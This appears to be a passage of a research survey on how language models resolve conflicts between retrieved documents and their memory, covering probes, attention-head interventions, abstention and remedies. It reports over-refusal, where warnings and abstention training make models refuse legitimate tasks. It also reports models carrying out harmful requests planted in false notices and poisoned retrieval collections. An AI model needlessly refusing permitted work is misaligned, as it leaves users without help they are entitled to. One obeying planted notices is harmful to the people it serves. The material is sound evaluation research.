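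Researchers look at the computation behind the answer to find out which failure occurred. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models. The largest model the researchers below examined this way has 35 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion.

### Layers, heads and probes

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, attention heads and a feed-forward network add to every list. The attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next token. Researchers call the numbers a model computes along the way activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations are different for every prompt.

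A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for the council example, a researcher would collect several hundred prompts in which two notices agree and several hundred in which they don't, and record the final token's activations at one layer. The probe is the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. If it also separates new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes conflicting notices from consistent ones.

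To show that a model uses information found in its activations, researchers have to delete, strengthen or replace some of those activations and check whether the answer changes. Finding the information isn't enough, because it may be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer, just as a warm engine shows that someone has driven a car but the warmth doesn't make the car move.

### Can a probe find the conflict?

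When a text contradicts a model's memory, the model's internal activations can contain a signal of the conflict. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) found such a signal in the middle layers, and it became harder to read in later ones. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), the signal peaked at layers 13 and 14, while a probe that predicted whether the model would use the text or its memory improved up to layer 16. The paper suggests that the model detects the conflict before it chooses a source. The order of the layers is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that detection influences the choice.

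In September 2026, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar signal in conflicts between documents. They took the items in ContextConflict, where accuracy varies widely by kind of conflict, and paired each with a consistent version that had the same question but no contradiction. They then trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b. (The direction that such a probe finds in the activations is a concept vector.)

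For most kinds of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers. Conflicts over time and between people with the same name became readable earliest, while misinformation and incompatible lines of reasoning became readable in later layers. Opposing viewpoints were easiest to read in the middle of the network. The probes did much worse on some implicit conflicts. They separated viewpoints well when the documents made opposite claims, but hardly better than chance when news articles differed only in emphasis and framing.

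The high scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the consistent versions, mostly by deleting the conflicting documents. The temporal items averaged only 2.3 documents, so many of their consistent versions probably had just one. A probe could score well on these by detecting the number of documents. In the misinformation items, GPT-5 had written some of the deleted documents, so its style is another possible clue. Length can't always be enough, because the news article sets also lost documents and the probes still failed on them. A cleaner test would replace each conflicting document with an agreeing one of the same length.

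#### Steering towards a more even reading

Yang and colleagues' intervention targeted the models' preference for the first document. They ran each document through the model separately, averaged the resulting activations, and compared this average with the activations for all the documents together, which leaned towards those of the first document. They used a fifth of the data to calculate a fixed correction towards the average, then added it to the activations at every step of the answer. They did not strengthen or remove the conflict signal to see whether the model would then report the conflict.

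The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the remaining data. For comparison, it includes a more general method that makes the model rely more on the whole context.

| Model and method | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, even reading | +12.2 | +7.9 | +19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, more reliance on context | +9.4 | +4.3 | +15.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, even reading | +10.0 | +4.2 | +0.9 |
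| gpt-oss-20b, more reliance on context | +6.4 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

The general method produced about 70% of the total gain, so much of the benefit may come from using the documents more rather than more evenly. Llama's inferential score rose only to 37.0%, little more than guessing would score on many of those questions. In summaries, the correction made Llama use the documents more evenly for all three kinds of conflict, and gpt-oss-20b for two.

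### Heads for memory and heads for context

Interventions on attention heads come closer to showing what makes a model answer from its memory or from a text. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave eight models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, prompts that stated a false capital, such as Rome for France, and then asked for the real one. They used only capitals that the models had memorized.

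In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, information about the question reached the final token first. In later layers, some heads brought in the capital from the model's memory, and others copied the false one from the prompt. Jin and colleagues called them memory heads and context heads. When they added a true sentence to the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from that sentence instead of recalling it. So an answer that matches a model's memory may have been copied from the prompt.

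To find the important heads, the researchers ran each prompt again with the false capital blanked out. They inserted one head's output from this run into the original run and measured how the probabilities of the two capitals changed. Switching off the heads that favored the text raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over the eight models. Switching off those that favored memory raised the share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions were less reliable. When GPT-2 XL was told to answer from memory, the share of answers from memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

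#### One head can do both jobs

The division into two kinds of head turned out to be too neat. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a fluent passage supporting the same falsehood. In Gemma 2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital when the model saw only the sentence. With the passage, removing two of these heads had the opposite effect. For one of them, the change went from +13 percentage points to −17. (The paper calls the four "context heads", but by Jin's definition, heads whose removal favors the text are memory heads. The reversal is the same under either name.)

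The effects of changing several heads also weren't additive. With the false passage, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the most helpful single head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14%.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model that has to learn two tasks, recalling facts and copying words from the text. One head in its second layer can learn both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the head gives the remembered fact if

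exp(*a*ₘ) × *w*ₘ > exp(*a*꜀) × *w*꜀

and otherwise copies. Here *a*ₘ and *a*꜀ are how strongly the head attends to the subject of the fact and to the word it could copy, and *w*ₘ and *w*꜀ are how strongly it then promotes each answer. In a real model, these strengths would depend on the prompt. Since attention enters through an exponential, a modest change could reverse the outcome.

The small model also shows why removing more heads can backfire. The head that copies depends on another head in the first layer. Without that other head, the copying head starts recalling the fact instead, so removing both heads removes the recalled fact.

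Their method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected attention heads without intervening, and the second adds scaled versions of those outputs. The table shows the percentage of true answers two models gave, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Model and method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
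| Gemma 2B, heads switched off (Jin) | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, heads switched off (Jin) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The models almost never gave the true answer after a false passage, but an intervention that added no new facts recovered nearly all the answers they had known, so the passage had evidently not erased the memory. This recovery doesn't show that the models had detected a conflict, because a copied fact can override a remembered one without any part of the network comparing them.

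The intervention also doesn't distinguish false passages from genuine updates. A setting that restores the answer "Paris" after a false passage would presumably also restore the outdated answer "Boston" after the genuine Devers press release. The same method can instead push the model toward the text, which raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6% on five tests scored on following the text.

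Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed on a wider range of models that the choice appears late. They converted the activations after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In all the model families they tested, the probabilities of the remembered and false capitals clearly diverged only in the second half of the network.

### When the conflict is within memory

When a model has learned two incompatible facts, researchers have no conflicting text to remove. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) therefore created such conflicts by training four small models on biographies of invented people. Half of the 2,000 people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. The researchers also trained a second version of each model on the same people without the contradictions.

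In GPT-2 XL, certainty about the next word rose at the same rate for both twins until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept rising for the twin with consistent biographies but fell for the other as the competing university gained probability. The other three models showed the same split in their last few layers.

The researchers then tried to make the conflicted model switch to its other answer. They replaced one attention layer's output with the consistent twin's, or used JuICE to amplify 30 heads that supported the other answer. They repeated this with real subjects from DynamicQA. The table shows how often the answer switched, with results from the best layer for each model and set of facts.

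| Model | Layer replaced: invented people | Layer replaced: real subjects | Heads amplified: invented people | Heads amplified: real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Amplifying attention heads worked better than replacing a layer, but the method multiplies the heads' contribution by five. Its success shows that these heads can change the answer when amplified that strongly, but not that they normally determine it. The conflicts about real subjects were also artificial, because the researchers had trained the models on altered facts. Conflicts from ordinary training, such as whether the answer is Andy Jassy or Matt Garman, may be even harder to shift, since both versions can appear in many different texts.

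Pham and colleagues found no set of heads that settles conflicts in general. Heads that were important in at least half the cases switched only 3–29% of answers about real subjects, depending on the model. They suggest that each fact has its own set of heads and the prompt determines which set is more active. Their search was fairly coarse, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

### Why a model answers when it should abstain

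*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the supplied text lacked a necessary fact.

Each model's preference between answering and abstaining was measured before it wrote anything. Some possible first tokens begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and the others begin an answer. The margin is the score of the top answering token minus that of the top abstaining token, so a positive margin predicts an answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

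The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of them, meaning the model was about to answer when it should have declined.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward network. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure formed the "circuit", a median of 5.2% of the gated parts. The parts that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers, and the margin rose through the first 80% of the network even when the model eventually abstained. The parts that promote abstention acted mainly after that. On this account, models answer too often because the parts that promote abstention act late and too weakly.

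The interventions support only part of this account. Strengthening the abstention parts by up to three times made the models more cautious but not much better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. They answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but refused 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%.

Removing the parts labelled "answer-promoting" made the models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These parts seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, rather than simply pushing towards an answer. The label can be misleading because the gating method selects parts by how differently they act on the two kinds of question.

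A small classifier using the circuit's activations made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar classifier using randomly chosen parts outside the circuit reached only 69.4%. The model evidently leaves some useful information unused when it decides. Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from the published averages, answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The method also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

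### Retrieval agents that acknowledge a contradiction and ignore it

*Telling an update from a falsehood* described models whose reasoning mentions that a fact can change but whose answers ignore it. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues reported a similar gap in systems that collect documents over a conversation. They simulated six conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment, and added misleading documents to the collection. In the third turn, the user asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and in the fourth, to recommend what to do.

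Models that acknowledged the contradiction more often did not give safer recommendations. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged it in 51% of conversations and gave a dangerous recommendation in 67%, compared with 12% and 18% for Mistral-7B. But both measures are poor. A keyword list identified the acknowledgements, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41–68% of them. The automated judge's ratings of danger barely matched people's ratings, and it often marked a response as dangerous just for discussing a risk.

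Human labels, which two people gave to 450 pairs of responses, provide stronger evidence. In the four main models, the rate of dangerous recommendations differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement. Among Qwen models, the share of acknowledging responses that still recommended something dangerous rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91% at 32 billion, although these figures are based on few cases.

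Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent the danger internally but fail to act on it. Their probe only weakly supports this. It used Qwen2.5-7B's activations in the third turn to predict whether the later recommendation would be dangerous, with 64.5% accuracy compared with 50% by chance. It did best at the first layer, where the model has done little beyond encoding the words, so it may have learned which topics or phrasings tend to lead to dangerous recommendations.

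Yu and colleagues also examined attention in 100 responses. Relative attention to words such as "conflicting" was two to four times as high when the model's recommendation was dangerous, which counts against the idea that information about the contradiction had been lost. But attention to a word doesn't show how that word affected the recommendation. They describe this evidence as correlational and say that a proper test would alter the activations involved in choosing a recommendation and check whether the gap disappears.

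## Remedies and what they cost

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the activations that shifts a model between relying on its memory and relying on the text. It works for simple facts, retrieved documents, past conversations and explicit rules. Like the interventions in the last section, it doesn't help the model determine which source is right. Developers can also change the prompt, the way the model picks each word, its training, or the system that supplies its documents. Most of these remedies have the same limitation, so a gain on one kind of question often brings a loss on another, which many papers don't measure.

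### Changing the instructions

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to report any contradictions it finds. As earlier sections showed, models then report more conflicts but still leave many unreported. Asking gpt-oss-20b to consider whether a fact can change made it accept more true updates, but also more falsehoods.

Another approach is to have the model compare its memory with the documents before it answers. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a prompt in which the model first gives its own answer, then resolves any difference from the retrieved text. As the paper acknowledges, the model's "own" answer isn't independent of that text, which is already in the context. Sun and colleagues' memory task showed how strongly a passage in the context can influence a model.

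It would be safer to ask the question in a separate request without the document, then paste the answer into the main prompt. This adds a request and may make the model harder to correct, since Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its old answer more often when that answer was in the prompt.

A third option is to warn the model that it may encounter misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues could measure both the benefit and the drawback of this warning because they paired each of their 196 false notices with a genuine one. The table shows how often models carried out the harmful request in a false notice and the legitimate request in a genuine one. In every case, the model first rated the notice's credibility.

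| Model | Harmful actions: no warning | Harmful actions: warning | Legitimate tasks: no warning | Legitimate tasks: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning helped Gemma 2 27B and had a modest downside. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices but blocked 41 legitimate tasks per 100 genuine ones. If the two kinds of notice were equally common, Gemini would act correctly 80% of the time without the warning and about 70% with it.

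One reason for this drawback is that 117 of the false notices concerned schedules, places or procedures, and the models had no information that could show they were false. A warning can't supply that information, so it can only make a model more reluctant in general. Adding examples of false notices and refutations to the warning worked no better than the warning alone.

### Changing how the model picks words

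Before each word, a model gives every candidate a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. *Context-aware decoding*, the method proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*, calculates these scores twice, once with the context and once without it, and combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with context − *a* × score without context

The weight *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and at 0 the model works as usual. Suppose a document gives a new answer, the model remembers an old one, and *a* is 0.5:

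| | With context | Without context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Old answer | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8 |

The document raised the new answer's score by 2.0 and lowered the old answer's by 0.8, and the method adds half of each change again. If these are the only two candidates, the adjustment raises the new answer's probability from 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 45%, to 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%.

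This calculation doesn't depend on whether the new answer is true. If the forged Devers release produced the same scores as the genuine one, the Cubs would also rise from 45% to 77%.

The method's best-known results come from Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages, where the test counts the false name as correct. With *a* set to 1, the score of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 XXL already followed the swapped passages 73.0% of the time and gained only 4.1 points. Its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which the paper attributes to its having been trained on those questions. Current assistants nearly always adopt the answer in a single document, so they too have little to gain.

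#### Misleading and redundant passages

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, measured how much accuracy falls when a passage mentions a plausible wrong answer. For example, the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979, but the passage mentions an announcement in 1978. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.4% of such questions correctly without a passage, 36.2% with one, and 11.4% with a passage and context-aware decoding. The first drop may partly reflect the model following the prompt, which told it to use only the passage. That doesn't explain the second drop, because the prompt was the same.

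Context-aware decoding also lowered accuracy when the passage contained the right answer, from 77.6% to 60.4%. For example, the model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly without context-aware decoding, but with it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose Gambon scores 5.0 with the passage and 4.0 without it, while Harris scores 4.5 and 1.0. With *a* at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 5.5 for Gambon and 6.25 for Harris. The method gives a larger boost to answers whose scores rise more when the passage is present, and the score of an answer the model already knew has less room to rise.

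Tao and Agrawal propose a gate to prevent this. The gate ignores the passage for a word if the two sets of probabilities nearly agree and the model is confident without it. Otherwise the model uses the passage, and it needs an adjustment like the one above for only 1–2% of words.

The gate's threshold involves the same trade-off as the other remedies. In a version with only the first of these steps, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers that the model kept despite misleading passages from 78.6% to 94.4%. It also cut accuracy on questions where the passage could correct a mistake from 90.2% to 45.5%.

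It is unclear how much the full method helps. In the main results, it raised Llama's accuracy with misleading passages from 36.2% to 66.0%. But in a check on 100 questions with the same model, accuracy rose only from 29% to 31%, and when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, it rose from 51.3% to 52.2%. The harm from context-aware decoding is better established, since accuracy also fell sharply, to 32.5%, when GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

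#### Setting the reliability of the source

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes the assumption behind such methods an explicit setting for how often the context is right. This setting resembles the source's reliability in the worked example on telling an update from a falsehood. On documents with altered facts, the method scored 35.6 points higher than ordinary reading for a Qwen model and 16.4 higher for a Llama model. On correct documents, it scored slightly lower than ordinary reading when set for an unreliable source, but for Qwen this drop disappeared when it was set for a reliable one.

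The method helps only when the model knows enough to notice that a document is wrong. Someone also has to choose the setting, for example by checking a random sample of the documents.

### Changing the training

#### Rewarding a justified "I don't know"

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain and explain what is missing. For example, if the task is to compute *x*² + *y* but *y* is never defined, the correct response is "I don't know", with an explanation that *y* is undefined.

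They first trained the model on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. About 30% of the questions in this second stage were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
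| Unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation |

On the team's own test, published in April 2026, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. The model both abstained and gave the right explanation for 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Needless refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. On two tests the model had not been trained for, abstention improved less, from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

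After the training, the model did almost as well on answerable questions as the original. But the extra training might have improved accuracy anyway, so a fairer comparison is with a version trained without unanswerable questions. That version answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and needlessly refused only 0.5%, but it abstained on just 4.4% of unanswerable ones. By this comparison, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points and raised needless refusals by about 20.

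The penalty for needless refusals determines how sure the model must be before it abstains. Suppose it gets half of the answerable questions right, and 80% of its explanations for unanswerable ones are right. The model then earns more by abstaining only if it is at least 64% sure the question is unanswerable. Without the penalty, this threshold falls to 37%. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%, but needless refusals rose to 36.2%.

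Abstain-R1's rewards teach the model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but not to admit when it doesn't know an answer that exists. If asked for an obscure birthday, for example, it scores 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for "I don't know", so it does better by guessing. The scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues instead penalises the wrong guess.

Much of the improvement can also be achieved without training. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2%, with a needless refusal rate of 23.2%. Only a specially formatted "I don't know" counts as abstaining in this test, so the model may have learned the format from the examples as much as it learned when to abstain.

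#### Training against misinformation

In October 2026, Kanaan and colleagues reported training two models to refuse 249 false notices and to do what 249 genuine ones requested. They trained a control version of each model only on genuine notices. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. Here "rated" means the model had to rate the message's credibility before acting.

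| | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful: genuine notices only | Harmful: both kinds | Genuine tasks: untrained | Genuine tasks: both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rated | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not rated | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rated | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, not rated | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

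With the rating step, training prevented most of Llama's harmful actions with almost no loss in the genuine tasks it completed. Gemma became even safer but stopped completing about one genuine task in seven. Without the rating step, training no longer reduced the number of genuine tasks completed, but it gave much less protection against harmful actions. Llama's results without this step also varied so much between the three training runs that the improvement may be due to chance.

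Training only on genuine notices made both models more likely to accept false ones. Training an agent only to complete tasks may therefore make it less cautious. The test used the same simulated tools as the training and didn't measure whether the models had become worse at other tasks.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* trains models on pairs of answers to the same question, one with retrieved text and one without, so that they can learn when each is better. It reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods when the retrieved text is false, and no loss when it is accurate. This approach is promising because it rewards models for choosing between the retrieved text and their own knowledge instead of always favoring one.

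### Changing the system around the model

#### Checking documents before they enter

A company can look for contradictions before anyone asks a question. In Zahweh and colleagues' system, a detector compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection. If it finds a contradiction, it holds the new passage back until a person chooses to keep the old version, the new one or both, or writes a replacement. This kept most altered passages from the model but did not clearly improve its answers.

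The main drawback is the human work required. Of 860 passages in the test, 173 needed a human decision, and only 7 of those were false alarms. Half of the documents were altered copies of the other half, so an ordinary collection would probably need fewer decisions.

The check also delays true updates. A press release about a trade contradicts the club's existing player list, so the system would hold it back until someone reviewed it. A reviewer who kept the old list would stop the update from reaching the model. The test avoided this problem because its simulated reviewer always chose the original version, which was always right. The check would also miss a false document about a new subject, because nothing in the collection would contradict it.

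The system can also keep both versions and attach a warning to the answer. It raised a warning for 81% of the questions where it retrieved both versions, and for 14% of questions with no conflicting pair. This method adds about ten language-model checks per question.

#### TruthfulRAG and other pipelines

*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang) breaks the retrieved text into simple statements, such as "Devers – plays for – Giants", and links them into chains relevant to the question. For each chain, the system compares the model's uncertainty when it answers with the chain and when it answers without any retrieved text. It keeps only the chains that increase uncertainty by more than a set amount, on the theory that they contradict the model's memory. The model then answers from those chains.

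The method raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across four collections from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8%. On recent news questions, where the text corrects an outdated memory, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 85.0%. Either half of the method gave most of the average gain on its own, as accuracy averaged 77.4% with only the chains and 76.4% with only the uncertainty filter.

TruthfulRAG relies on the retrieved text being correct. A forged document can make the model less certain just as a genuine one can, so the filter may select it too. FaithEval, one of the four collections, includes false passages to test whether models follow them. TruthfulRAG is therefore better suited to a well-maintained document collection than to the open web.

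The paper did test questions without conflicts, where the method raised accuracy slightly, from 89.9% to 93.2% on one set and from 97.9% to 98.3% on another. An older prompting method called KRE shows why such controls matter. It improved the average score of Mistral-7B on the four conflict collections from 62.2% to 68.8%, which looks like a success. But with GPT-4o-mini, the only model given the conflict-free questions, it lowered accuracy on them from 89.9% to 44.1% and from 97.9% to 83.2%. (It also did badly on that model's conflict questions.)

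Peng, Tang and colleagues, in *Navigating Unreliable Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (June 2026), assume that neither memory nor text is reliable. Their system, MACR, uses a form of semantic entropy to estimate how confident the model is. If the model is confident, it writes down what it knows. If not, the system retrieves more documents. Three agents, each a language model with its own task, then work out explicit rules from the material, analyse the conflicts and resolve them. According to the paper, MACR clearly outperforms earlier methods and shows users how it resolved each conflict.

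MACR's weak point is its confidence estimate. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently, so MACR may treat an outdated answer as further evidence against the correction. In *Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues focus on contradictions between documents. They have the model set out the reasoning behind each side separately before it judges between them.

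#### Conformal abstention

A system can also decide whether to show an answer after the model has written it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, do this with a threshold taken from questions whose answers are known:

1. The model answers *n* such questions, and a program gives each answer an uncertainty score.
2. The tester chooses 1 − *α*, the share of questions the system should answer. The threshold is the score at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
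3. For a new question, the system shows the model's answer if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

With 999 questions and a target of 50%, the threshold is the 500th lowest score. The method then guarantees that the chance of answering a new question is at least 50% and less than 50.1%. This covers only how often the system answers. A second guarantee concerns how often those answers are right:

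P(right, given an answer) ≥ (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*

Here *c* is the number of right answers among the *n* questions, and 1 − *β* is roughly the share of those right answers that fall at or below the threshold. Suppose 400 of the 999 answers are right, and 300 of those fall at or below the threshold. The formula gives 0.748/0.501 × 0.400, or about 60%, compared with 40% if the system answered every question. But the system also withholds the other 100 right answers.

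In tests on six datasets with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the answers the system showed were right 75.0% of the time on average. As the system declines fewer questions, its accuracy approaches that of the model without a filter.

Both guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same pool. A change in the facts or a batch of forged documents can break this assumption. The guarantees also hold only on average, so a system can meet them and still be wrong about most rare diseases. The second guarantee treats the observed accuracy, *c*/*n*, as the exact chance that a new answer is right, but it is only an estimate and could be far off with a few dozen questions.

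The method can't catch every confident mistake either, because an outdated answer with a low uncertainty score still passes the threshold. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues trained a separate program to recognise patterns in the model's activations that accompany right answers. It separated right from wrong answers better than the standard scores did, but it needs access to the activations and many labelled questions. The team used 80% of each dataset to build it.

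### An acceptance test

Anyone choosing a remedy should test the system with and without it, on the same questions, in this order:

1. *True updates.* The model has an outdated answer in memory, and the document gives the current one. It passes if it adopts the new answer.
2. *Falsehoods.* The model knows the right answer, and the document contradicts it. It passes if it doesn't present the false claim as fact. These documents should match the true updates in length and style, so that the model can't separate them by appearance.
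3. *Contradictory pairs.* Two documents disagree, and the question doesn't mention it. The model passes if it reports the conflict and, where the evidence allows, settles it.
4. *Unanswerable questions.* A necessary detail is missing. The model passes if it says so instead of inventing the detail.
5. *Conflict-free controls.* The documents agree with each other and with the model's memory. The model passes if it gives the right answer without a needless refusal or warning.

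In this invented example, a company tests a warning that documents may be false, using 200 questions of each kind:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True updates | 90% | 73% |
| Falsehoods | 30% | 62% |
| Contradictory pairs | 35% | 45% |
| Unanswerable questions | 50% | 65% |
| Conflict-free controls | 95% | 88% |
| Average | 60% | 66.6% |

Judging by the average, the company should add the warning. The warning also did more than make the model reject everything more often, because the sum of the first two rows rose from 120 to 135 points. But the model now rejects more than a quarter of true updates, up from a tenth.

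The company's real questions won't be divided equally among the five kinds. Suppose that, of every 1,000 questions, 900 involve no conflict, 60 involve a true update, 20 a contradictory pair, 10 a falsehood and 10 a missing detail. The system would handle about 924 correctly without the warning and 858 with it. The warning would prevent the system from accepting about 3 falsehoods but cause about 70 more errors of other types. The warning is worth adding only if accepting a falsehood is at least 22 times as bad as one of those other errors, which may be true for a system that makes payments but probably isn't for one that answers questions about holiday leave.
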